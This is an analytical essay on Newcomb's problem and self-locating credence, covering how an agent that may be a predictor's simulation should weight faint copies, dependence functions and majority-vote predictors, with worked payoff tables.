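### Many faint copies

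If things that faintly resemble the agent get any weight, enough of them will outweigh the original. A million models with a weight of 0.0001 each have a total weight of 100, compared with 1 for the original, so the agent should be 99% confident of being one of the models. Other people raise the same problem, because they also resemble the agent to some extent. If each of the world's eight billion people had a weight of 0.0001, their total weight would be 800,000, and the agent would have to be almost certain that it was somebody else.

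The agent can tell from its memories that it isn't somebody else, but excluding other people this way relies on the all-or-nothing test. If the fidelity rule applies only to candidates that pass that test, the agent can't distinguish any of the remaining candidates' experiences from its own, and a defender of the rule must explain why some of them should still count for less. Setting a minimum fidelity would also exclude the faint copies, but it would bring back the sharp line the rule was supposed to avoid.

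Exact duplicates can also outweigh the original. Elga notes that Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same subjective state as him and facing torture if they surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the Earth's fate depending on such a "brain race". Under the fidelity rule, this race would be easier to run, because enough crude copies would also work.

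An agent can also be nearly certain that it is a faint model and still take both boxes. Suppose the predictor runs the million faint models and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the share that one-box. Each model's choice then changes that probability by one in a million. Consider an agent that follows causal decision theory and treats the others' choices as fixed. By one-boxing, it would expect to gain about $1 from the 99% chance that it is a model and lose about $10 from the 1% chance that it is the original, so it takes both boxes. If every model counted fully, the same agent would take one box.

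### Discounting twice

A rough model can have less influence as well as less weight. A predictor that knows its model is rough might follow it only a fraction s of the time and otherwise rely on how people usually choose. Then d = s, and if w = s too, their product is s². The table shows the effect of each discount for a very rough model at the usual stakes and for a better model with a sure sum of $500,000.

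| Discount applied | Gain if s = 0.03 and k = $1,000 | Gain if s = 0.6 and k = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight only (w = s, d = 1) | $28,155 | $62,500 |
| Influence only (w = 1, d = s) | $14,500 | $50,000 |
| Both (w = d = s) | −$97 | −$87,500 |

In both columns, one-boxing is still the better choice under either discount alone, but two-boxing is better when both are applied. Applying both may be right, because a rough model could warrant a discount on both its weight and its influence. But if the agent reduces the weight only because a rough model predicts badly, it has counted the same defect twice.

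A predictor might follow even a very rough model without exception, so that d is 1 however low s is. In Neal's example of the careless assistant, the model is accurate but its influence is below 1, and there is no reason to reduce its weight. Roughness can also matter without affecting the weight, as Neal's calculations for evidential decision theory show. With even odds of being the simulation, one-boxing gains $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. If R were as low as 0.7, the gain would fall to $699,300, while the gain under causal decision theory would remain $499,500.

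### How steady is the credence?

The fidelity rule works best for small changes. Improving a model's fidelity from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the credence in being the model only from 0.333 to 0.338. Under the all-or-nothing view, a tiny improvement that made the model's experience indistinguishable from the agent's would raise that credence from 0 to 1/2. A steep formula like s^10 is less steady, because improving fidelity from 0.50 to 0.51 would raise the model's weight from just below the usual threshold of 0.001 to just above it.

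The rule doesn't determine whether identical runs of a rough model count once or twice, so the agent still has to decide that separately.

The rule fails the test of ignorance badly. An agent normally doesn't know how detailed the predictor's model is, and it couldn't work out s even from a full description of the model, because there is no agreed measure of resemblance. The all-or-nothing view requires less information, since the agent needs to know only whether the model's experience would match its own. At the usual stakes, though, neither view requires much precision if the predictor always follows its model.

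An agent may have no self-consistent choice if a model copies some ways of thinking better than others. Suppose a model has a fidelity of 0.9 for an agent who acts on habit and takes both boxes, but only 0.2 for one who works through a long argument for taking one. With d = 1 and a sure sum of $500,000, an agent who expects to one-box calculates that one-boxing loses $250,000, while an agent who expects to two-box calculates that it gains about $210,000. Whichever choice the agent expects to make, the other looks better. At the usual stakes the problem disappears, because both weights are far above the threshold.

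## Weighting a model by how closely the prediction follows the choice

The fidelity rule is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure how closely a model resembles the agent. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from how the prediction varies with the agent's policy, regardless of what happens inside the predictor. They then look for self-locating credences that would let an agent follow causal decision theory and still endorse the policy that is best to adopt in advance.

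### The dependence function

Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The dependence function F(p) gives the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing. If the predictor follows a single perfect simulation of the agent, F(p) = p. If it ignores the agent and tosses a coin, F(p) = 0.5 for every p. Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent is certain to one-box and 0.25 if the agent is certain to two-box. The straight line F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p joins these points.

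Before the problem begins, a policy has an expected payoff of

V(p) = M × F(p) + k × (1 − p),

where M is the opaque prize and k is the sure sum. With the 75% predictor and the usual sums, certain one-boxing is worth $750,000 and certain two-boxing is worth $251,000. One-boxing is therefore the best advance policy, by $499,000. If F is curved, the advantage of one-boxing slightly more often depends on the current value of p. That advantage is the slope of V, which equals M × F′(p) − k, where F′(p) is the slope of F at p.

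In the general version, any number of things can depend on the agent's policy, each with its own dependence function. Cooper and colleagues call them dependants. A dependant could be a predictor or a twin who reasons similarly. The original is also a dependant, with F(p) = p, because it does whatever its policy selects. A dependence function describes only how the agent expects two policies to vary together, so a slope in F doesn't mean that the agent's choice causes the prediction.

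### Exact copies and the absentminded driver

The method builds on an older result about agents who face the same choice more than once without knowing it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar planning his trip home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The intersections look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

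The driver's plan must be the same at both intersections. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

When the driver reaches an intersection, he has to judge which one it is. Piccione and Rubinstein call his beliefs consistent if they match each intersection's share of his visits over many repeated trips. He reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so his credences should be 3/5 for the first and 2/5 for the second. This is thirding, with each visit to an intersection treated as a candidate for the current one.

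These credences seem to undermine the plan. If the driver could choose a new p at the intersection for the rest of the trip, he would lower it from 2/3 to 1/3, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical. A reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), accepts that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but denies any inconsistency.

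The conflict disappears if the driver can change only his present act and treats his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. Exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first intersection, he will reach the motel with probability 2/3 and home with probability 1/3, which is worth 2 on average. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. Neither act is better, so the plan to continue two times out of three is self-consistent.

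Halving gives a different result. A halver would give the first intersection a credence of 2/3, because a third of trips include only that intersection and the rest include both. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would abandon the plan and always continue.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an optimal advance policy is self-consistent in this sense whenever all the candidates are exact copies that use thirding. In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) reached the closely related conclusion that every optimal strategy meets a condition he calls constrained time consistency.

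The proof depends on what happens when the agent raises p by a tiny amount, ε. At each place where it chooses, the choice changes with probability ε. The chance that two choices change is of the order of ε², which is small enough to ignore. The expected payoff therefore changes by ε times a sum, which multiplies the effect of changing the act at each place by the expected number of times the agent is there. Thirding sets credences in proportion to exactly these expected numbers. It follows that

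slope of V = expected number of candidates × expected causal gain.

For the driver, the slope is 4 − 6p, the expected number of candidates is 1 + p, and the gain from continuing is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). At the best policy, no small change in p raises V, so no act the agent could switch to has a positive gain.

### Three descriptions of the 75% predictor

To apply this result to a predictor, Cooper and colleagues first try to describe the prediction as produced by exact copies of the agent. Suppose the predictor runs N simulations, each of which one-boxes independently with probability p, and then applies a fixed rule, which can include chance, to their choices. If this procedure reproduces F(p) at every p, the agent can use thirding to divide its credence among the original and the simulations.

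The 75% predictor might work in several ways. In Cooper and colleagues' version, it tosses a coin. After tails it simulates the agent and follows the simulated choice, and after heads it fills the opaque box at random. It could instead always run one simulation, then follow the simulated choice with probability 0.75 and do the opposite otherwise. It could also run a second simulation and ignore the result. All three methods give F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, so neither the agent nor anyone watching the boxes could tell them apart.

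| What the predictor does | Expected number of candidates | Credence in being a simulation | Gain from one-boxing | Gain × number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates and obeys after tails, fills at random after heads | 1.5 | 1/3 | $332,667 | $499,000 |
| Runs one simulation and obeys it 75% of the time | 2 | 1/2 | $249,500 | $499,000 |
| Does the same but runs a second simulation and ignores it | 3 | 2/3 | $166,333 | $499,000 |

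In the first row, the gain is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000. In the second, the simulation's choice changes the probability that the box is full from 0.25 to 0.75, so its influence is 0.5 and the gain is 1/2 × $500,000 − 1/2 × $1,000. In the third, the agent doesn't know which simulation the predictor will ignore, so its average influence falls to 0.25 and the gain is 2/3 × $250,000 − 1/3 × $1,000.

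The credence doubles from the first row to the last, but the final column equals the advance gain of $499,000 in every row. The number of candidates is always positive, so the gain from one-boxing has the same sign as the advance gain under every description. An agent that knows F can therefore choose without knowing which description is true.

A halver can't rely on this. Suppose the sure sum is $400,000. In advance, always one-boxing still has a higher expected value than always two-boxing, $750,000 against $650,000. But under the coin-toss description, a halver has a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation, and expects one-boxing to lose 3/4 × $400,000 − 1/4 × $1,000,000 = $50,000. Under the second description, the halver expects one-boxing to gain $50,000. The halver's choice therefore depends on a detail of the predictor's procedure that never affects its predictions.

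### When simulations can reproduce a prediction

Not every dependence function F fits a simulation description. Each pattern of choices by N simulations has a probability that is a product of N factors, each equal to p or 1 − p, so F must be a polynomial in p. For two acts, Cooper and colleagues show that a polynomial works if it stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does, or if it is always 0 or always 1.

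The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails this condition. It describes a predictor who is sure to predict one-boxing if the agent tosses a fair coin, and sure to predict two-boxing if the agent is certain of either act. If the predictor simulated the coin-tosser N times, there would be a 1/2^N chance that all N simulations two-boxed. In that case the predictor would have to predict two-boxing, since a committed two-boxer would produce the same results. So it couldn't be sure to predict one-boxing for the coin-tosser.

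Simulations can still approximate any continuous dependence function. The predictor runs N simulations, finds the share that one-box, and predicts one-boxing with a probability equal to F of that share. As N grows, the resulting dependence function approaches F at every p, and the best advance policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original. The agent's credence in being the original also shrinks towards zero, because each improvement adds simulations.

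An approximation can be close to F in value and still have the wrong slope. Cooper and colleagues add small ripples to F so that the curve is flat at many points. In a simple problem whose payoff is just F(p), each flat point is a self-consistent policy of the approximate problem. By making the ripples smaller and closer together, they can make every policy a limit of self-consistent ones. A best policy is such a limit however the approximations are built. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this is true of far fewer policies, though they don't work out which ones.

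The solution is to match the slope directly. A causal reasoner who expects to follow a policy only has to compare single acts, given that policy, so the simulations only need to reproduce F at the expected p and very close to it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when F has a definite slope there. The agent then treats its policy as evidence about the number and kind of simulations, but doesn't treat its choice as a cause of them.

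Letting the weight depend on the expected policy caused trouble in earlier examples because the influence stayed at 1, so the product w × d changed with the weight. Here the product has to match F, so the influence has to change in the opposite direction whenever the weight changes.

### Weight times influence equals the slope

Cooper and colleagues' most general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, does not use simulations. It extends what they call Generalised Thirding, which applies thirding to problems with any number of places and choices. Each dependant has a weight w, and the agent multiplies the dependant's expected number by w when dividing its credence. Each dependant also has a transformation function, which turns the agent's chosen act into probabilities for what the dependant does.

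For Newcomb's problem, let t₁ be the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing if the agent is the model and one-boxes, and let t₂ be the probability that it predicts one-boxing if the agent is the model and two-boxes. The model's influence is d = t₁ − t₂. As the agent's policy moves towards certain one-boxing, the definition requires F to move towards t₁ at w times that rate. The same applies to t₂ when the policy moves towards certain two-boxing.

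If the agent moves a small fraction ε of the way from p to certain one-boxing, p rises by ε(1 − p) and F changes by about ε(1 − p)F′(p). If it moves the same fraction of the way to certain two-boxing, p falls by εp and F changes by about −εpF′(p). After dividing by ε, the requirements are

(1 − p) × F′(p) = w × (t₁ − F(p))

−p × F′(p) = w × (t₂ − F(p)).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

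F′(p) = w × (t₁ − t₂) = w × d.

The earlier formula for the gain from one-boxing was (w × d × M − k)/(1 + w). Replacing w × d with F′(p) gives (M × F′(p) − k)/(1 + w), whose numerator is the slope of V. The weight now appears only in the denominator, so it affects the size of the gain but not its sign. The same holds for several dependants, with the total expected weight replacing 1 + w.

To discount a rough model without counting the same defect twice, any reduction in w or d must therefore leave their product equal to the slope of F.

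The probabilities t₁ and t₂ must lie between 0 and 1, which sets a minimum weight. For the 75% predictor and an agent who expects to one-box, t₁ = 0.75 and t₂ = 0.75 − 0.5/w, so w must be at least 2/3. At that minimum, the credence in being the model is 2/5 and the gain is $299,400. At a weight of 100, the credence is 100/101 and the gain is about $4,941. The agent should take one box in both cases.

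The coin-toss description corresponds to w = 0.5 and d = 1, which is below this minimum. It still uses thirding correctly, because the simulation has a 50% chance of existing, but it covers only the cases in which the simulation runs. The weights are supposed to cover the whole prediction, including the random filling after heads. Averaging t₁ and t₂ with the agent's own probabilities p and 1 − p should therefore give F(p). With t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0, the average is p, which equals F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p only at p = 0.5. The comparison of acts is still right at every p, because it depends only on t₁ − t₂.

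A predictor that could read the agent's source code could calculate p directly, so it might not need to sample choices. This suggests a simpler method, in which an agent that might be the prediction passes its whole policy through F. Cooper and colleagues test this with a game in which the agent may pay $1 to open one of two boxes. The predictor runs four simulations. If all four open the same box, it puts $3 in the other one; if all four decline, it puts $3 in a box at random; and if they differ, it leaves both boxes empty. The best advance policy is to open a box about 4.6% of the time and favour one box over the other by about 79 to 21. Under the simpler method, an agent expecting to follow this policy would prefer to always open the less favoured box, whether it was the original or the prediction. So the best policy is not self-consistent under that method, but it is with the weights.

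### Twins who disagree about who they are

In Cooper and colleagues' main example, the police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with the other by refusing to testify, or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories and wakes twice to make the choice. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to Dorothea.

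| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

In one version, Dorothea takes a different drug, which has a 0.2 probability of confusing her so that she chooses at random. If she would cooperate with probability p when clear-headed, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1 overall. She believes that Theodora will cooperate on both awakenings with this same probability, so the probability that Theodora cooperates on each awakening is √(0.8p + 0.1).

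Cooperating lowers Dorothea's payoff by 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation raises it by 3. Dorothea's advance payoff is therefore 2 + 0.8p + 0.1, which is highest when p = 1. A square root is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations reproduces Theodora's behaviour exactly. But the curve has a definite slope at every p, so both the local method and the general one apply.

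With the local method, Cooper and colleagues use one simulation for Dorothea and one for each of Theodora's awakenings. With the general method, they give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and each awakening a weight of 2. The table compares the results for a Dorothea who expects to cooperate.

| | Local simulations | General weights |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in being herself | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Loss from cooperating if she is herself | 1.6 | 2 |
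| Gain from cooperating if she is Theodora | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Overall gain from cooperating | 0.267 | 0.167 |
| Total weight | 3 | 4.8 |
| Overall gain × total weight | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both methods recommend cooperating, and the last row equals the slope of Dorothea's advance payoff. Cooper and colleagues prove that the two methods always endorse the same policies, even though Dorothea is twice as confident that she is Dorothea under one method as under the other.

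The second column contains a small error. Cooper and colleagues combine the weight of 0.8 with an identity transformation, which means that Dorothea does exactly what she chooses if she is herself. As with the coin toss, this meets their definition only at p = 0.5. The comparison still holds because it depends on the product of weight and influence, which is correct. One way to repair the example is to give Dorothea a weight of 1 and let the drug apply, so that she cooperates with probability 0.9 if she chooses to cooperate and 0.1 if she chooses to defect. Her credence in being herself then becomes 1/5 and the overall gain is 0.16, which is again 0.8 when multiplied by the total weight of 5.

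### Self-consistent policies that do badly

Under this method, the best advance policy is always self-consistent, but other policies can be too. The agent will keep to a policy p between 0 and 1 if V is flat there, to p = 0 if V doesn't rise as p increases from 0, and to p = 1 if V doesn't fall as p approaches 1.

In the other version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes no drug and Theodora tends to be more indecisive than she is, with F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The best advance policy is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. Never cooperating is also self-consistent and is worth about 2.08. The worst policy, cooperating with probability of about 0.36, is worth only 1.68. It is self-consistent too, because V is flat at its minimum as well as at its maximum, so a Dorothea who expects to follow that policy sees no advantage in either act.

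The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p². The predictor is still right 75% of the time about agents who are certain to take one box or certain to take both. But the slope of F is p, which is 0 for an agent who expects to two-box. That agent calculates that one-boxing would only lose it the $1,000, so it keeps taking both boxes and gets $251,000 on average, instead of the $750,000 it would average if it were certain to take one box.

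An agent therefore needs to know more than the predictor's record, which might show F at p = 0 and p = 1 but not its slope. This is a serious gap when the agent is deciding how to treat a predictor. Still, someone could estimate the slope, which measures how predictions vary with behaviour, by observing agents who one-box with different probabilities. The fidelity rule leaves a larger gap, because no such experiment would show the correct weight for a model with half its memories missing.

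An agent could avoid the bad self-consistent policies by choosing the one with the highest advance payoff. But an agent that can make this comparison has already worked out the best advance policy, so it no longer needs the credences to find it.

### Poisoned wine and linked choices

Cooper and colleagues also prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating credence works for every dependence function. They require a reasonable theory to meet two conditions. The first, faithfulness, is that if an exact copy of the agent might exist, the agent gives some credence to being that copy and thinks that choosing an act in the copy's situation makes the act more likely. The second is that the agent gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. They call theories that break the second condition fanciful.

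In their counterexample, an agent will receive a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisons the wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. The best advance policy is never to drink.

Now suppose the agent expects to follow that policy. If it is the predictor's model, its choice makes no difference, because nobody will drink the wine whether it is poisoned or not. If it is the original, the wine is safe because the predictor foresaw that the agent wouldn't drink, so drinking would gain 1. Any theory that meets both conditions gives the agent some credence in being the original with safe wine and none in being the original with poisoned wine. Drinking therefore looks better, and the best policy isn't self-consistent.

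The example depends on F jumping from 0 when p = 0 to 1 when p is even slightly higher. If the probability of poison rose steeply but smoothly, say as 1,000p for very small p, the best policy would be to drink about once in 202,000 times, and this policy would be self-consistent. A predictor that learns about the agent only by running a finite number of simulations can't produce the jump, because it can't distinguish an agent that never drinks from one that almost never does. A predictor that reads the agent's code might be able to distinguish them.

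The method also assumes that the original and its models randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with a version of the two-box game in which the predictor runs only one simulation and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not open. If the simulation opens neither box, the predictor fills one at random. If the original and the simulation randomise independently, picking a box at random earns $0.50 on average. If they always make the same choice, opening a box always loses $1, so the best policy is to open neither.

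But an agent that expects to decline will believe that each box has a 50% chance of containing $3. If it is the original, opening one for $1 gains it $0.50 on average. If it is the simulation, its choice doesn't matter, because the original will decline. So it prefers to open a box as long as it gives any probability to being the original, regardless of how the weights are assigned.

This restriction matters for digital agents because identical runs produce the same supposedly random choices. The assumption makes no difference for an agent that is certain to one-box, because such an agent has nothing to randomise. But the proof doesn't apply to identical runs of a policy that mixes two acts.

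### Beliefs about location or bookkeeping

Infinitely many weights satisfy the definition for any given F, and the agent has no evidence that favours one over another. Even the original's weight isn't fixed. Against the 75% predictor, an agent that expects to one-box could give the original a weight of 10 and the model a weight of 1, so its credence in being the model would be 1/11. To compensate, it would have to assume that if it is the original and decides to take both boxes, it will still take one box nine times out of ten. The formula still gives a gain of about $45,364 from one-boxing, but nobody facing the boxes would believe that assumption about themselves.

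The weights come from dividing the slope of F into two factors and calling one of them a credence. Anyone who only wanted the best policy could skip this division and calculate V directly. Cooper and colleagues say explicitly that they also want beliefs that justify a good policy to the agent while it is choosing. They compare the result to an equilibrium, in which the beliefs are correct given the policy and the policy is best given the beliefs.

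They offer several reasons to regard the weights as beliefs. First, they suggest that anything that acts exactly as the agent does should count as a copy of it. Second, the credences can't depend on the payoffs, so the agent can't adjust them when someone changes the sums in the boxes. Third, the weights are connected to actual counts. If N simulations reproduce F near the agent's policy, N is always an acceptable weight, and the credences are the ones thirding would give an agent whose predictor really ran N simulations.

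The connection doesn't hold in reverse. For F(p) = 16p⁴/(1 + 16p⁴) at p = 0.5, the smallest acceptable weight is 2, with an influence of 1. If this weight were a count, there would be two simulations that each determine the prediction completely, which is impossible when they disagree. Cooper and colleagues prove that no procedure averaging two simulations or fewer has the right slope at that point. So some weights can't be the number of copies the agent might be.

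The credences can also conflict with what the agent sees. Cooper and colleagues let an agent give credence to being someone whose observations differ from its own, since otherwise twins in a prisoner's dilemma could fail to reach the best policy merely because their shoes were different colours. But a twin who sees her own shoes has excellent evidence of which twin she is. Giving substantial credence to being the other one may lead her to the right act, but it isn't a sensible response to that evidence. On the all-or-nothing view of rough copies, she should give no credence to being the other twin.

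The belief interpretation is therefore most convincing when a predictor runs simulations that the agent can't distinguish from itself. It is least convincing for predictors like Neal's, who only sorts people into categories. If the agent thinks its policy is evidence of its category, F has a slope, and the agent must give some weight to being the prediction. At the usual stakes, even a slope of 0.002 is enough to favor one-boxing, whereas Neal takes both boxes.

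The disagreement comes from how Cooper and colleagues define the best advance policy. They treat the policy as evidence about the prediction, as evidential decision theory does. They note that if a predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, committing later to one-box would not affect the prediction, so causal decision theory would recommend two-boxing even in advance. A causal reasoner who accepts that recommendation has no reason to adopt credences designed to support one-boxing.

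## Predictors that run several imperfect simulations

A predictor that can't simulate the agent perfectly could run several simulations and predict the choice most of them make. Neal notes that this would be pointless if the simulations were deterministic, because they would all make the same choice. But a predictor that can't measure a brain exactly could add randomness to each simulation to represent the missing details, and several such simulations would be a better guide than one.

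When a predictor follows a single simulation, that simulation's choice determines what goes in the opaque box, which is why one-boxing always gained $499,500. When three simulations vote, each one affects the prediction only if the other two disagree, so its influence depends on how the agent expects the others to choose.

### The majority of three

Neal considers agents who randomise on purpose, leaving aside accidental variation, such as one simulation getting distracted while thinking about decision theory. The original and the three simulations each one-box with probability p, independently of one another, and they all know how the predictor works. The agent can't tell which of the four it is, so it has credence 3/4 that it is a simulation and 1/4 that it is the original.

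If the agent is a simulation, the other two split with probability 2p(1 − p), because either of them could be the one that one-boxes. The gain from one-boxing is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000.

This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, and the larger solution is p ≈ 0.99983. An agent who expects to one-box with that probability has no reason to prefer either act. If p were slightly higher, the other simulations would split less often, so two-boxing would look better. One-boxing would look better if p were slightly lower. Neal therefore calls this policy stable.

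It is also the best advance policy. The majority one-boxes with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which simplifies to 3p² − 2p³, so the original's expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The slope of this payoff is $6,000,000p(1 − p) − $1,000, four times the agent's gain, as the slope rule requires with four candidates. The best policy pays an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always one-boxing. Under this policy, the original takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which adds about 17 cents on average, but the small risk that two simulations take both boxes costs about half of that.

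Neal thinks these eight cents refute the idea that the original and its simulations are one person who must make the same choice everywhere. The eight cents do come from occasions when the original takes both boxes and most of its simulations don't. But all four still share a policy, because Neal assumes that the agent expects the others to randomise with the same probability as itself. This fits Aaronson's description of separate beings with common interests better than it fits the idea of one person in several places.

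The extra money also depends on how the agent randomises. Neal's example of mental randomising is to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know the sum until you work it out, but an accurate simulation of you would get the same result. All four candidates would then make the same choice, and the best policy would be to take one box every time.

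### When certain one-boxing defeats itself

Neal doesn't apply his formula to agents who are certain of their choice, but it favors two-boxing for them. At p = 1 the other two simulations never split, so a simulation's vote changes nothing and one-boxing loses $250, as it does for an agent that counts three identical runs separately. The same is true at p = 0. Certain one-boxing is therefore not self-consistent, while certain two-boxing is, although it pays only $1,000.

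An agent that can randomise is unlikely to get stuck there. The solutions of p(1 − p) = 1/6,000 are about 0.00017 and 0.99983, and the agent gains by raising p, its probability of one-boxing, everywhere between them. An agent that starts out thinking there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will one-box therefore keeps raising p until it reaches 0.99983. An agent that can't randomise must either always one-box or always two-box, and only two-boxing is self-consistent. It gets $1,000, when always one-boxing would have paid $1,000,000.

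This result requires unusually precise knowledge of the predictor. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability c that the predictor runs a single simulation and follows it, and a probability 1 − c that it runs three. The expected number of candidates is 2c + 4(1 − c), or 4 − 2c. For a thirder who expects to one-box for certain, the gain is

(c × $1,000,000 − $1,000)/(4 − 2c).

This is positive whenever c is above 0.001. With a 1% chance of a single simulation, the gain is about $2,261, and one-boxing with certainty is self-consistent again.

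Accidental errors can also restore the reason to one-box. Suppose each simulation has a 1% chance of getting distracted and taking both boxes. The other two then disagree 1.98% of the time, and an agent who isn't distracted gains $14,600 by one-boxing. An error rate slightly above 1 in 6,000 would be enough to make the gain positive. So if the predictor holds a vote because its simulations are imperfect, those imperfections may also give the agent a reason to take one box.

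### Adding more simulations

The formula extends to any odd number of simulations, N. The agent's credence that it is a simulation is N/(N + 1), and one simulation's vote changes the result only if the others split evenly. In the table, the middle columns assume that every candidate one-boxes 99% of the time, and the last column gives the best advance policy for each N.

| Simulations | Credence in being one | Chance that one vote matters | Gain from one-boxing | Best advance policy (p) |
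|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 100% | $499,500 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1.98% | $14,600 | 0.99983 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 0.059% | $323 | 0.9942 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 0.0019% | −$108 | 0.9804 |

Adding simulations to the vote makes the agent more confident that it is a simulation, but gives each simulation less influence on the prediction. With seven simulations, an agent who expects to one-box 99% of the time is 87.5% confident that it is one of them, yet still prefers to take both boxes.

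The added weight and the lost influence cancelled exactly when the predictor ignored an extra model, but they don't cancel in a vote. The total weight of three simulations multiplied by the influence of each is 6p(1 − p), which is close to 0 for an agent that has almost made up its mind but reaches 1.5 when p = 1/2. If an undecided agent changes its policy slightly, the prediction therefore shifts more than it would if the predictor ran one simulation.

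As the number of simulations grows, the best policy approaches one-boxing just over half the time. A majority of the simulations then almost always one-boxes, while the original takes both boxes nearly half the time, so the expected payoff approaches $1,000,500. Neal describes a similar predictor when he asks whether Newcomb's problem should allow randomising. Half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell which group each person is in and predicts the more likely act. It is right 80% of the time, but someone who has settled on 0.8 can be sure that the opaque box is full, and the act they end up taking gives no further evidence about the prediction.

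### Runs in lockstep

Neal's formula assumes that the simulations randomise separately. Identical deterministic runs, such as three that vote only to guard against hardware faults, always vote the same way.

The gain from one-boxing then depends on how many candidates the agent counts and how many runs it thinks it controls. The table compares the combinations already described with one in which each run gets a third of the credit for the prediction.

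| Total weight of the three runs | Influence of the agent's choice | Gain if the sure sum is $1,000 | Largest sure sum worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (it controls one run) | −$250 | $0 |
| 3 | 1 (it controls all three) | $749,750 | $3,000,000 |
| 3 | 1/3 (the runs divide the credit) | $249,750 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 (the runs are one candidate) | $499,500 | $1,000,000 |

Since the runs always agree, the predictor foresees one-boxing with probability p, and one-boxing is better in advance whenever the sure sum is below $1,000,000. Only the last two rows give that answer. A counting rule therefore needs a matching rule about what the agent's choice changes.

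The influence of 1/3 is hard to defend as a causal claim. If a fault made one run choose differently, the other two would outvote it, so that run's influence is 0. If someone edited the program before it started, all three runs would change, so the influence of the edit is 1. Neither comparison gives 1/3, so an agent that counts the runs separately needs a principle for dividing credit that ordinary causal reasoning doesn't provide.

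Counting the runs once avoids this difficulty, but a small change can bring it back. Suppose the walls in the three simulations differ by a barely perceptible shade, and the agent still one-boxes in all of them. The rule now gives the simulations three shares of credence because the three experiences are distinct. If the agent also treats its choice as affecting only one of them, the gain falls from $499,500 to −$250. With a vote, such a change alters the decision at the usual stakes, whereas in the earlier examples it did so only at unusual ones.

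### A predictor that simulates once or twice

The number of simulations can also depend on what the simulated agent does. In *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, Drescher (2022) considers a version of the problem in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. To predict the choice, the predictor has to simulate the agent seeing the million, seeing that it is missing, or both.

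Under a scheme that Drescher calls "1.5 sim.", the predictor first simulates the agent with one of the two arrangements. It stops if the agent's response fits what the agent saw, that is, if the agent takes one box when the million is there or both when it isn't. Otherwise the predictor runs a second simulation with the other arrangement. Drescher leaves out agents who take one box only when the million is missing. The predictor might leave both boxes empty for them, and anyone who saw that would know they weren't in a simulation. If the predictor is equally likely to start with either arrangement and the agent has no known leaning, there are four equally likely histories.

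| Contents in the first simulation | Contents in the second simulation | Contents the original sees |
|---|---|---|
| Million | No second simulation | Million |
| Million | No million | No million |
| No million | No second simulation | No million |
| No million | Million | Million |

The average number of simulations is 1.5. An agent that sees the million could be in any of five positions, three in simulations and two in reality. A thirder treats the five as equally likely and so has a credence of 3/5 in being a simulation.

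A halver first divides each history's probability among everyone in it, including those who see no million. The three simulations that see the million get shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3 of their histories, and the two originals get 1/2 and 1/3. The halver's credence in being a simulation is therefore 7/12, or about 0.58. A halver who divides each history's probability only among those who see the million gets 2/3 instead. So the rules give different answers for this predictor, and halvers also disagree with one another about who counts as a candidate. Drescher points out that thirding and the more inclusive form of halving would both give 2/3 if the predictor always simulated both arrangements.

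The disagreement doesn't affect the choice at the usual stakes. If the predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever the simulated agent fails to take one box on seeing the million, the expected gain from one-boxing is about $583,000 for an agent whose credence that it is simulated is 7/12, and about $666,000 if that credence is 2/3.

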